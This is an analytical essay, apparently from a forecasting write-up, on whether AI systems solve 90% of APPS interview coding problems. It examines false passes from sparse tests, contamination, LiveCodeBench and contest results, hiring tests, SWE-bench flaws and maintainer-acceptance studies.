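The test set has 890 problems with two test cases each. GPT-Neo solved four of them correctly. Its programs for the other 886 were wrong, but eight of those programs still passed the tests. A wrong program therefore had a 0.9% chance of passing, which is the false positive rate by the standard definition. But someone looking at a list of solved problems wants to know how many of the solutions are wrong, and eight of the 12 programs that passed were wrong, or 67%.

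Li and colleagues, the AlphaCode team, used the second denominator. They took 50 APPS problems that a one-billion-parameter model had apparently solved and read one passing program for each. About 60% of the programs were wrong. About another 10% were correct but used a method too slow for the problem. GPT-2's solution to the even-substrings problem might also be too slow on a long enough string.

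The two audits give fairly similar results when measured in the same way. Hendrycks and colleagues checked GPT-Neo passes on problems with two or three tests and found that half were false.

AlphaCode's figure is still surprisingly high, given that its sample wasn't limited to problems with two or three tests. Much of the reason is probably that the model wrote up to 10,000 programs per problem. If each wrong program has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the tests, about ten out of 10,000 will pass, and the problem will look solved.

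None of these percentages can be applied directly to a strong model that submits one program. Let $a$ be the share of problems the model really solves and $f$ the chance that a wrong program passes. Then

$$\text{measured score}=a+(1-a)f$$

GPT-Neo correctly solved so few problems that even a small $f$ produced more false passes than true ones. A model near 90% writes fewer wrong programs, so few can pass by accident. With $f$ at 0.9%, a measured score of 90% would correspond to a true score of 89.9%, a difference that would hardly matter.

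But $f$ is probably much higher for a strong model. GPT-Neo's wrong programs often failed on ordinary inputs, so almost any test would catch them. A strong model's wrong programs are more likely to fail only in some rare case, such as an empty list or a very large number, and two or three tests may not include it. If 10% of its wrong programs passed, a measured score of 90% would mean a true score of 88.9%, and if 30% passed, the true score would be 85.7%. Neither audit shows which figure is closer for a model like o3.

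Many APPS problems have few tests. The average is 21 per problem, but 890 problems have only two and 765 have three, which together make up a third of the 5,000 test problems. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2024) built CodeJudge-Eval, a benchmark of how well models judge whether other models' programs are correct. They needed reliable verdicts on every kind of error, so they kept only interview problems with more than 80 test cases. Just 178 of the 3,000 qualified. The threshold is demanding, and a problem with 40 good tests may be sound, but the result gives some idea of how few of the problems have thorough tests.

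### Right programs that fail

The grader can also make the opposite error, a false negative, by rejecting a correct program. Hendrycks and colleagues did not look for false negatives. They assumed there were none because the test cases came from websites with many users, who would presumably have complained about a broken test.

That argument is reasonable for the websites but weaker for APPS, which uses their test cases but not their grading software. Each site has its own judging system, and the APPS team wrote a replacement that merges the functions of several. The replacement can easily leave out something the original systems handled, especially for problems with more than one right answer.

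Suppose a problem asks for the numbers 1 to 3 in any order that leaves no number in its original place. Both "2 3 1" and "3 1 2" are correct. Contest websites handle this with a checker, a small program that tests whether an answer satisfies the conditions. A grader that only compares the answer with one stored output will accept one and reject the other. A model that always gave a correct answer would still fail about half the time on this one test, and nearly always on a set of twenty larger tests.

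Some problem statements are also defective. Li and colleagues found APPS test problems written in Russian and one with no description. A modern model can read Russian, but it has little chance of solving a problem that has no description.

Nobody seems to have published a count of such faults in the 3,000 interview problems, and the available clues are loose. One clue is APPS+, a cleaned version of the dataset that excludes entries with syntax errors in the code or poor descriptions. It has 7,456 problems, according to *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026). APPS has 10,000, so about a quarter are missing. That fraction is not an estimate of how many tests are broken, because a syntax error in a stored human solution does not affect the tests.

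The other clue comes from the training half of APPS. For *MoTCoder*, GPT-4o tidied up about 117,000 human solutions by renaming variables and adding comments, with instructions not to change what the programs did. Only 64% of the results passed the tests. GPT-4o must have broken some of the programs, and we don't know how many of the originals would also have failed. Still, the pass rate would probably have been higher if the human solutions and the tests were all correct.

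Even a modest number of broken problems matters a good deal at 90%. Suppose 5% of the interview problems reject every correct answer. That is 150 problems, which leaves 2,850 that a system can actually solve. A system that solves 94% of those gets

$$0.95\times 0.94=89.3\%$$

It has solved 2,679 problems and misses the mark by 21. To reach 90% it would need to solve 94.7% of the sound problems. If 10% of the problems were broken, it would need to solve every one of the others, and beyond 10% no system could reach the mark by solving problems correctly. (It might still get there by memory. A model that has seen the stored solution to a problem can reproduce its output even where the grader wrongly rejects all the alternatives.)

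The two kinds of error change the score in opposite directions. If one in five of the system's wrong programs on the sound problems also passed by accident, its score would rise from 89.3% to 90.4%, crossing the 90% threshold with no change in its real ability.

Broken tests also matter more under the Metaculus clause than under Roger's rule. A correct program that fails a broken test counts as a failure under the clause, but a judge applying Roger's rule could fairly give it credit.

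### Has the mark been passed, and when?

Chance adds less uncertainty than the tests do. For a score of 90% on 3,000 problems, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{3000}}\approx 0.55\%$$

or about half a percentage point. With 100 problems it would be three points. The half point applies if the 3,000 problems are treated as a sample of interview problems in general. Both forecasting rules are about these particular problems, so what matters for them is how much a system's score changes from one run to the next, which is normally less. A model that solves the same 2,700 problems every time has no such variation at all. A reported 91% would therefore be safely above the line on the official tests, while 90.2% might not survive a second run.

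There is strong but indirect evidence that some system is able to solve more than 90% of the sound problems. GPT-4o failed to solve 44% of the interview problems with a single draft. A system would have to solve about three-quarters of those to reach 90%. The SEMAG result suggests that running code and fixing mistakes can solve roughly half of them, if its small sample is representative.

The rest would have to come from a better model, and GPT-4o's successors did much better on Codeforces. The interview level excludes the hardest Codeforces problems, so a model with o1's contest results would probably solve most of the medium-difficulty problems that GPT-4o missed if it could run its code. OpenAI's o3 was stronger than o1.

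On this evidence, the first system to solve 90% of the sound interview problems probably appeared in 2025, though o1 may have been good enough in late 2024. Models without long reasoning probably hadn't reached 90% before then, since GPT-4o was still well short even with help. Contamination would, if anything, make the date earlier, because the rules allow systems that have seen the problems.

The date of an official 90% score is less certain. If fewer than about 5% of the problems are broken, it is probably also in 2025, or early 2026 at the latest. If close to 10% are broken, even the best models of late 2026 might score just under 90% on the original tests while solving nearly every solvable problem.

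## How well do the systems do on problems they cannot have seen?

The APPS problems come from public websites, where they often appear with people's solutions, so a recent model's training data probably includes many of them. Researchers call this contamination. A high score on a contaminated test may come from skill, memory or both, and the score alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

A model that has seen the seven-line solution to the even-substrings problem can reproduce it without working out why only the last digit matters. One way to tell the difference would be to ask for the number of substrings divisible by five, but APPS has no such variations. A model that understands the method would need to change only one line, while one that has only memorised the solution may be unable to adapt it.

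Developers can try to delete test problems from the training data. But searches for matching text miss reworded problems, so *LiveCodeBench* uses problems written after the developers collected the training data (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024).

### Dating the problems

LiveCodeBench takes its problems from regular contests on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records the date of each contest. Researchers test a model on problems published after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. In May 2024 the benchmark had 511 problems from contests since May 2023, with an average of 17 tests each. Jain and colleagues left out problems with more than one right answer, which avoids one of the likely grading faults in APPS. They drew ten answers per problem and averaged the results to get pass@1.

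The dates also make contamination visible. If a model has memorised old problems, its score should fall at about its own cutoff. Jain and colleagues found this pattern in three families of models:

- DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter coding model came out in September 2023, and its scores dropped sharply on LeetCode problems published after August. The version without instruction training went from about 60% on the May problems to about 0% on the September ones.
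- GPT-4o's scores dropped on LeetCode problems from November 2023 onwards, which is when its training data ended.
- Codestral, a coding model from the French company Mistral, solved 36.5% of the problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% of the later ones.

A rise in the difficulty of LeetCode's problems probably doesn't explain the drop, because GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 and several other models showed no large change over the same months. But the monthly figures are noisy. The set has 235 LeetCode problems from about a year, or fewer than 20 a month, so a fall from 60% to zero probably exaggerates the effect. The drop also hardly appeared on AtCoder problems, so memory may help much more on problems from some websites than from others. APPS takes some of its problems from LeetCode.

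Nobody can repeat this test on APPS, because all its problems are older than any current model's training cutoff. For a rough comparison, GPT-4-Turbo solved 24.5% of the medium LiveCodeBench problems published after its cutoff, with one answer per problem. GPT-4o, released about half a year after GPT-4-Turbo, solved 55.6% of the interview-level problems in APPS. Memorization could explain some of that gap, but so could easier problems in APPS, less thorough tests or the difference between the two models.

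### Scores at interview difficulty

LiveCodeBench's medium level is the closest match to a coding interview. Its LeetCode problems are those the site labels "medium". Its Codeforces and AtCoder problems come from the middle of the difficulty range that remained after Jain and colleagues removed the hardest contests. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) judge in *OJBench* that most of LiveCodeBench is of interview difficulty.

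Wang and colleagues also give scores by level for three reasoning models on LiveCodeBench problems from January to May 2025. The models came out that spring, so few of the problems could have been in their training data.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, low-effort setting | 97.8% | 76.4% | 36.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 74.5% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100% | 72.7% | 28.0% |

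The medium score had therefore roughly tripled in a year, from GPT-4-Turbo's 24.5% to about 75%. These scores are for single answers, and o4-mini was not using its full reasoning effort, but they are still well below 90%.

Later scores are higher but usually combine easy, medium and hard problems. In March 2026, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues) reported that a small open model from NVIDIA solved 87.2% of the LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to May 2025, and 88.4% with tools. If the model solved every easy problem and failed hard problems about 2.3 times as often as medium ones, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did, it solved about 87% of the medium ones, assuming the same mix of levels as in the 511 problems of May 2024. The estimate is closer to 90% if the newer set has a larger share of hard problems.

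But this model came out ten months after the last of those problems and could have seen any of them, so the dates don't protect its score as they do the 2025 scores. LiveCodeBench measures performance on unseen problems only if researchers keep moving the window forward, but many papers use a fixed version to compare models.

### What a Codeforces rating means

Harder benchmarks often describe both problems and models by their Codeforces rating. Codeforces rates contestants by their results against each other, using a version of the Elo system from chess, and it rates problems on the same scale. A contestant has a 50% chance of solving a problem with the same rating. For a contestant rated $r$ and a problem rated $d$, the Elo formula gives

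$$P(\text{solve})=\frac{1}{1+10^{(d-r)/400}}$$

A contestant needs a rating about 382 points above a problem's to have a 90% chance of solving it. The hardest Codeforces problems in LiveCodeBench's May 2024 set are rated 1,300, so a contestant would need a rating of about 1,680 to solve nine in ten of them.

| Period | Model | Rating | Rank among human contestants | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
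| 2023 | GPT-4 | 392 | Bottom 5% | OpenAI's own test |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 808 | Above 11% | OpenAI's own test, ten submissions |
| 2024 | o1 | 1,673 | Above 89% | OpenAI's own test, ten submissions |
| Mid-2025 | o4-mini, high-effort setting | 2,116 | Top 1.5% | One answer, no tools |
| Mid-2025 | o3 and o4-mini | Above 2,700 | Top 0.1% | Reported scores with tools, such as a terminal and web search |

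The two mid-2025 rows come from *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). They differ widely, mostly because the test conditions differed. Even without tools, ratings depend on who does the testing. Zheng and colleagues put GPT-4o at 592, about 200 points below OpenAI's figure. The table stops in mid-2025, so it understates what models could do by late 2026.

The formula implies that o1 could already solve about 90% of problems rated 1,300, but it assumes that models fail in the same pattern as people, and they don't. Zheng and colleagues found that people with a given rating are about equally good at different kinds of problem, while models vary a lot. The models did well on problems that called for standard techniques or step-by-step derivation, but badly on those that depended on spotting one short insight or had many special cases. Most had ratings below 1,500 in those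 weaker areas. A model with a high average rating can therefore miss a fair number of easy problems.

### Harder benchmarks

Those findings come from LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark that collects problems from Codeforces, the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) and the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC). The team records each problem while the contest is running, before solutions or discussions appear online. They leave out LeetCode because its problems are easier and more likely to be in training data. Former olympiad medallists labelled the first 584 problems by the skills they require.

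Problems rated up to 2,000 count as easy, those between 2,000 and 3,000 as medium, and those above 3,000 as hard. A world-class contestant can typically finish an easy problem in about 15 minutes, so the easy level includes problems well beyond those in an ordinary interview.

In the first tests, o4-mini at its high-effort setting solved 83.1% of the easy problems and 53.5% of the medium ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 70.4% of the easy problems and 25.4% of the medium ones, while GPT-4o solved 9.9% of the easy problems and none of the medium ones. None of the three solved a hard problem. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 71 easy and 71 medium problems. If that was the sample size, o4-mini's easy score has a margin of error of about nine points either way.

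The medallists also compared 125 failed programs by o3-mini with 125 by people of similar rating. The model made fewer coding slips but more often had the wrong idea for solving the problem. Models frequently submitted programs that failed the examples printed in the problem statement. Running the code first would have caught those errors, so the same models would score higher under Roger's rule.

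By September 2026, open models had far surpassed these results. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) compares ten of them on LiveCodeBench Pro, with one answer per problem. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came first with 83.8% over the whole set, followed by DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 78.2%. The comparison leaves out closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Google, which may well score higher.

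Some of this could again be memory, since the models are newer than many of the problems. One of the results in the same paper makes it unlikely that memory explains most of it. Ficek and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, took a small model that solved 17.6% of LiveCodeBench Pro and trained it on worked solutions to other contest problems, after removing every problem in the benchmark from that data. Its score rose to 71.6%. (DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the worked solutions, and it may have seen the benchmark. But it could pass on only its general methods, since none of its solutions were to those problems.)

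Scores for the easy level alone would be more useful for interviews. Nemotron-Cascade 2, the small model from March 2026, solved 87.0% of the easy problems from the second quarter of 2025, and 89.3% with tools. It solved 27.6% of the medium problems, and 36.8% with tools. In Ficek and colleagues' comparison, this model solved 45.6% of LiveCodeBench Pro, little more than half of GLM-5.2's score. GLM-5.2 probably solves more than 90% of the easy level, though the paper does not give its easy-level score.

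OJBench is harder still. It has 232 problems from ICPC contests and China's national olympiad, half of them in its hard category, and each problem has 32 tests on average. Wang and colleagues checked the tests against correct programs by human contestants and dropped the problems that failed. They also found that every model's score fell as they added more tests. With fewer tests, even the strongest models had passed some problems with wrong programs, which supports the suspicion that APPS's sparse tests inflate strong models' scores too.

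In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 38.9% of OJBench with one Python program per problem, and o4-mini solved 33.3%. Both did better in C++ (44.3% and 46.1%), where programs run faster and so are less likely to exceed the time limit. Each solved about 84% of the easy problems in Python. OJBench avoids contests that earlier benchmarks had used, but its problems were already public, so it tests difficulty more than novelty. Ficek and colleagues did not test the 2026 models on it.

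### Live contests

A live contest protects best against contamination, because nobody outside the organising team has seen the problems beforehand. Papers that use old contests lack this protection. For example, *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) rated o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro at medal level on past IOI and ICPC problems, which could have been in the models' training data.

The IOI is for school students, who compete individually. They get three problems and five hours on each of two days. Each problem is worth up to 100 points, with partial credit for programs that solve restricted versions. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem and learn how each one scored. About one contestant in twelve wins gold.

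At the ICPC World Finals, teams of three university students share one computer for five hours. The 2025 finals had 12 problems. A program earned credit only if it passed every test, and each wrong submission to a problem the team later solved added 20 minutes to the team's time. The top four teams won gold.

OpenAI entered a system in the IOI's online track for AI in August 2025. It reached a gold-level score and finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants. According to OpenAI, the system had the same time limit and 50-submission limit as the human contestants, and it had a basic terminal but no internet access. It combined several general-purpose reasoning models, none of them trained specifically for the IOI.

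The following month, OpenAI and Google reported gold-level results on the ICPC problems, within the five-hour limit. OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10, including one that no university team solved. Pykello's *49th ICPC World Finals Results* shows that the best human team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11. OpenAI said that its system solved 11 of the problems on the first try and needed nine tries for the other.

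In August 2026, Ficek and colleagues ran their own system on the IOI problems during the contest in Tashkent. It scored 535.4 out of 600, against a gold threshold of 361.12. The human champion, Xu Qiwen, scored 498.27 in a field of nearly 400, as People's Daily Online reported in *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). The NVIDIA team believes this was the first time an AI system had beaten the top human score on any IOI problem set. The run was unofficial, and the IOI did not supervise it.

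The system followed the contest's limits on time, internet access and submissions, but it worked very differently from a student:

1. For each problem, the model wrote 200 programs. Software grouped similar ones and submitted ten that differed from each other.
2. The model received the scores and some of the submitted programs, and wrote another 200. It did this until it had completed four rounds and used 40 submissions.
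3. In the last round, it wrote 1,000 programs. The software ran them all on inputs that the model had helped to create, ranked them, and submitted the best ten.

That comes to 1,800 programs per problem, and the whole run used up to 760 NVIDIA GB300 chips at once. Such an advantage in computing power is normal in these comparisons. For instance, the rules of Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI* require human time limits and no internet access but don't limit computing power.

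Ficek and colleagues also measured how much the repeated attempts help. On the 2025 IOI problems, a general version of their large model scored 304 points with one answer per problem and 502 after five rounds of ten submissions with feedback. On the 12 problems from the 2025 ICPC, it solved about seven (57.4%) with one answer per problem and an average of 9.6 when it could keep correcting itself.

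ICPC scheduled its 2026 World Finals for 15–20 November in Dubai. No report of an AI result there has surfaced.

### From contests to interviews

The systems had not seen these contest problems before, so they can't have solved them by recalling the answers. The problems are also far harder than anything in an ordinary coding interview, so a system that can solve a new olympiad problem has the knowledge and methods that an interview problem requires.

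However, the contest results do not give a success rate on interview problems. The NVIDIA system was allowed 50 graded answers per problem, with feedback from the official tests, while both forecasting rules allow only one. IOI scores also include partial credit, so a score of 535.4 out of 600 doesn't mean that the system fully solved 89% of the problems.

Reaching 90% also depends on rarely failing easy problems, which is a somewhat different skill from sometimes solving hard ones. In mid-2025, o4-mini solved more than half of LiveCodeBench Pro's medium problems, which are beyond nearly all human programmers, but failed about one in six of the easy ones.

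OpenAI's ICPC result is the closest of these to the forecasters' question. The system solved 11 of 12 problems with its first submission, which counts as success under Roger's rule, and the problems were much harder than interview problems. With only 12 problems, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 62% to nearly 100%. Still, a system that can do this would very probably solve more than 90% of new interview problems, given the same computing power and working tests.

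AI systems could probably pass coding interviews with unseen problems by September 2025, at least if they could use a lot of compute on each answer. Models giving one quick answer solved about 75% of medium problems in spring 2025. By late 2026, the best of them have probably passed 90% too, since a small open model was already close in March. A direct test would need only a few hundred medium problems published after a model's training cutoff, with one submission for each.

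## Do AI systems pass real technical interviews, and what does a pass show?

Models have passed real and simulated hiring tests since 2023, and on one of them a model matched the best applicant. None of these tests was a conversation with an interviewer. Passing is also weaker evidence that a model can do the job than it is for a person.

### Hiring tests that models have taken

LeetCode offers mock interviews that imitate the hiring rounds of large technology companies. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues at Microsoft, 2023) reports that GPT-4 solved every question in three rounds, labelled online assessment, phone interview and on-site interview. It took about ten minutes of the four and a half hours allowed, and LeetCode ranked it above at least 93% of users in each round.

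In these rounds, GPT-4 received typed problems and LeetCode ran its programs on test cases, much as APPS does, so they were not real interviews. GPT-4 may also have seen the questions in training. It solved only about 40% of the medium-difficulty LeetCode problems published after its training data ended, with one attempt at each.

OpenAI tested models on questions from its own interviews for research engineers and reported the results in the *o1 System Card* (2024), the safety report published with the o1 model. The test has 18 coding questions and 97 multiple-choice questions from an internal question bank, according to *Inside OpenAI's o1*, a summary by the AI testing company Maxim. OpenAI found that models excel at such short, self-contained problems, but warned that each question takes a person about an hour, while real research projects take months or years.

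The coding questions were less strict than either forecasting rule. OpenAI treated the test cases as part of the information given to the model, whereas in APPS they are hidden. With only 18 questions, each answer changes the score by more than five percentage points.

Anthropic's test is more informative because people and models worked on the same problem under the same time limit. Since early 2024, the company has used a take-home test to hire performance engineers, who make code run faster on AI chips. Hume explains in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026) how Claude models led Anthropic to redesign the test twice.

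Applicants get a simulated chip and a slow program that performs one operation at a time. They rewrite the program to use the chip's parallel hardware and are scored on how few clock cycles it takes. They may use AI tools. Over 1,000 people have taken the test, and dozens of them now work at Anthropic.

By May 2025, more than half of the applicants would have done better by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all of them within the four-hour limit. Hume found the point where Opus 4 began to do poorly, started a second version of the task from there, and cut the limit to two hours.

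That version lasted several months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the passing score in under an hour, then stopped because it wrongly concluded, as most people do, that the speed of the chip's memory ruled out further progress. When Hume gave the model the achievable cycle count, it found the trick that avoids the bottleneck, and it matched the best human score by the two-hour mark. The person who set that score had used Claude 4 heavily.

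| Who or what | Time | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 with extra computation | Many hours | 2,164 |
| Best human applicant | 2 hours | About 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, ordinary session | 2 hours | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with extra computation | 2 hours | 1,579 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with extra computation | 11.5 hours | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, improved set-up | Many hours | 1,363 |

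When Hume wrote, the fastest solution by a person with unlimited time was still much faster than any Claude had produced, though Anthropic has released several stronger models since.

Hume next tried a problem about rearranging data in a chip's memory. Opus 4.5 solved it when given more time to think, probably because many engineers have faced the same difficulty and its training data includes their solutions. Anthropic adopted a version made up of puzzles modelled on a series of video games, which use a tiny, deliberately awkward programming language. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle, and Hume's colleagues could outperform it on the set, but the puzzles resemble the job much less than the original test did.

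Anthropic's live interviews have the same weakness. In 2023, Hume wrote a question to test problem-solving more than knowledge. Claude 3 Opus solved the first part, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the second. Anthropic still uses the question because its other live questions aren't AI-resistant either.

### What an interviewer judges besides the program

An interviewer might introduce the even-substrings problem by saying only "count the even substrings of a string of digits." A careful applicant would ask whether a repeated substring counts twice. The APPS problem statement already specifies this, so it doesn't test whether a model can identify the ambiguity.

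The interviewer would also listen to the applicant's reasoning and might then change the task, for example by having the digits arrive one at a time with no room to store them. The fast method would still work because it never reuses earlier digits, but an applicant who had used the literal method would need to start again. A good applicant can explain why, but the test cases in APPS don't check an applicant's reasoning or ability to handle a changed task.

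Studies suggest that models were weak at these skills, at least until 2025. For *HumanEvalComm*, Wu and Fard (2024) rewrote the short HumanEval problems to make them ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. In more than 60% of cases, the models wrote code instead of asking a question.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested something close to a changing task in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split complete instructions into pieces and revealed them over several messages. Across six kinds of task, including programming, models scored on average 39% lower than when they got everything at once. They often committed to an answer early and then failed to recover when later messages contradicted it. The 2026 models may well handle this better, but coding contests don't test it, because each problem is complete from the start.

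Spoken reasoning is harder to compare. A chain of thought resembles a candidate thinking aloud, but models are usually trained to produce one that leads to a correct answer, whether or not anyone can follow it. DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which would have made a poor impression on an interviewer even when its answers were correct.

### How employers have changed their interviews

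Once a model can answer the questions, an applicant in a remote interview can secretly read out its answers. Employers have responded in two opposite ways.

Some companies have gone back to interviewing applicants in person. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in June 2025 that the company would bring back at least one in-person round to check that applicants knew the fundamentals.

Others let applicants use AI openly. Canva, an Australian design-software company, announced in June 2025 that it expected engineering applicants to use AI tools in their technical interviews, and it replaced its standard puzzles with vaguer, more realistic problems. The next month, the news site 404 Media reported that Meta planned to let some applicants use an AI assistant in coding interviews. In an internal message, Meta argued that this format was closer to how its developers work and would make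 cheating less useful.

Anthropic normally asks applicants to complete take-home tests without AI, but it made an exception for the performance engineering test. After Opus 4.5 matched the best applicant, some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume rejected the idea, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce and partly because the engineers would use AI on the job. Others suggested passing only applicants who did much better than Claude alone. But people typically spent half of the two hours understanding the problem, and Hume worried that by then Claude would be so far ahead that an applicant's best strategy would be to watch.

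An in-person round still tests whether someone can solve the puzzle, while an interview that allows AI tests what the person adds to a model that can already solve it.

### Why a pass predicts less for a model

An interview samples about an hour of work, and employers rely on it because the relevant skills tend to go together in people. Someone who can find the fast solution to an unfamiliar puzzle can usually learn to trace a fault through a large program. Anthropic's test seems to have worked this way, since the best scorer among the first applicants soon found a way around a compiler bug that was delaying a launch.

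Models' skills are less closely tied together than people's. Opus 4.5 matched the best applicant on the test, but Anthropic kept hiring performance engineers. A two-hour test can't easily measure the work that Hume says remains for them: difficult debugging, designing systems, finding ways to verify that those systems are correct, and simplifying Claude's code.

OpenAI's results for o1 showed a similar gap. The model did very well on interview questions, but in the same report it scored 40.9% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests the ability to repair real software.

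SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, a model gets the project's code and a user's description of a fault, and must fix it by changing the code. Hidden tests check that the fault is gone and that everything else still works. In a sample of 95 tasks, the original human fix changed about 17 lines on average, roughly the length of a human solution in APPS. Much of the extra difficulty compared with APPS is in finding where to make the change in a large codebase and making it without breaking other code.

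By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, but OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, both of which had also come up with APPS.

One problem is that some tests reject correct work. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that o3 did not solve reliably in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests demanded details that the description never mentioned. In one case, the tests imported a function called "get_annotation", so any fix that used a different name failed. Other tests checked for repairs that nobody had asked for.

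That comes to about 82 faulty tasks. If none of them could be solved from the description alone, the highest honest score would be

$$\frac{500-82}{500}=83.6\%$$

so a model at 80.9% would have almost nothing left to gain.

The other reason is contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged nearly impossible. In one of them, its chain of thought identified from memory the later version of the software that had introduced the parameter the tests required. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three reproduced some of the original fixes or descriptions, and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of models, now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

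### Would anyone accept the code?

Even a sound set of tests checks only what a program does. The people who maintain a software project also care about whether they can read the code and change it later. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written changes without telling them who or what had written each one. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that they would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging it means accepting it into the project.)

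That figure adjusts for the maintainers' inconsistency. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68% of them. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were about 24 points below their automated scores.

Bad style was one common reason for rejection, but some changes broke other code or did not fix the fault, despite passing every test. Grading an interview problem only by test cases would miss the same flaws.

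The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt, while a human contributor normally gets comments and revises the work. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a fixed limit on what the models can do, and thinks better instructions could resolve many of the problems. The comparison also included no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which dates from 2025.

In June 2026, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released FrontierCode, a benchmark that judges code by the standard that project maintainers apply. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Introducing FrontierCode* that correct code is now the minimum and that a benchmark should test whether a maintainer would merge it. A harder second version followed in October. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task.

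The instructions in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) are deliberately incomplete, whereas a task it cites from another benchmark spells out the required interface, the exceptions and even the target speed. A developer on a real project often gets a short request and has to infer the rest. For example, if a user reports a bug that also exists in a related piece of code, a thorough developer fixes it in both places.

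| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 raised the best score to 49.1% (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). This is an average mark across tasks, not the share of changes a maintainer would merge. Each task has a list of weighted criteria, and a change that fails any "blocking" criterion gets zero. A change that meets all the blocking criteria but misses some smaller points might get 80%. Since no task can earn more than full marks, Fable must have met all the blocking criteria on at least 49.1% of the tasks, and probably on somewhat more.

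The standard may also be higher than the projects' own. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, in part because reviewers repeatedly found small faults in the originals. Some code by good human developers would presumably lose marks too.

More computation doesn't seem to close the gap. At its highest effort setting, Fable cost an average of $44.70 per task and scored lower than at the next-highest setting. In the olympiad results, by contrast, extra attempts and feedback raised scores a great deal. A system can check a contest program by running it on examples, but it has no similar way to check its work against a preference the user never stated.

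### Tasks that take a day or more

The strongest argument against dismissing interview scores is that models now finish tasks that take people far longer than an interview. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's "time horizon".

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) puts the horizon at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The Opus 4.6 figure is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR added longer tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026)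 reports that by then GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

An hour-long puzzle is small by comparison. AI systems can now complete day-long software tasks with a clear goal, although a 50% success rate is much lower than an employer would want. In 2024, one could still object that o1 had passed an interview but couldn't keep working for a day, and OpenAI itself gave roughly the same warning.

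Models are still weak at work that software can't easily check. For its update, METR also asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Both tasks require judgement about what would be good, as many FrontierCode criteria do, though neither is ordinary programming.

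Interview scores overstate how well a model would do the whole job, though by less than they did in 2024. A model that passes can very probably write correct code when someone else has defined the problem, and by late 2026 that includes problems much larger than an interviewer could set. It may still do poorly when it has to work out what the user wants, a skill that a standard coding puzzle barely tests.

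## What did forecasters predict, and how close were they?

No public forecast seems to give a date for the 90% interview mark by itself. Barnett's question combines it with three other conditions, and Roger's market is about how the first system to reach it will reason. But forecasters have predicted scores on the easier and harder levels of APPS, ratings on Codeforces, and results on several other benchmarks. Their APPS forecasts were quite accurate, judged by the official results. One of those results looks wrong, though, and a forecast that seemed too high was far too low when compared with the corrected result.

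### How to read a forecast

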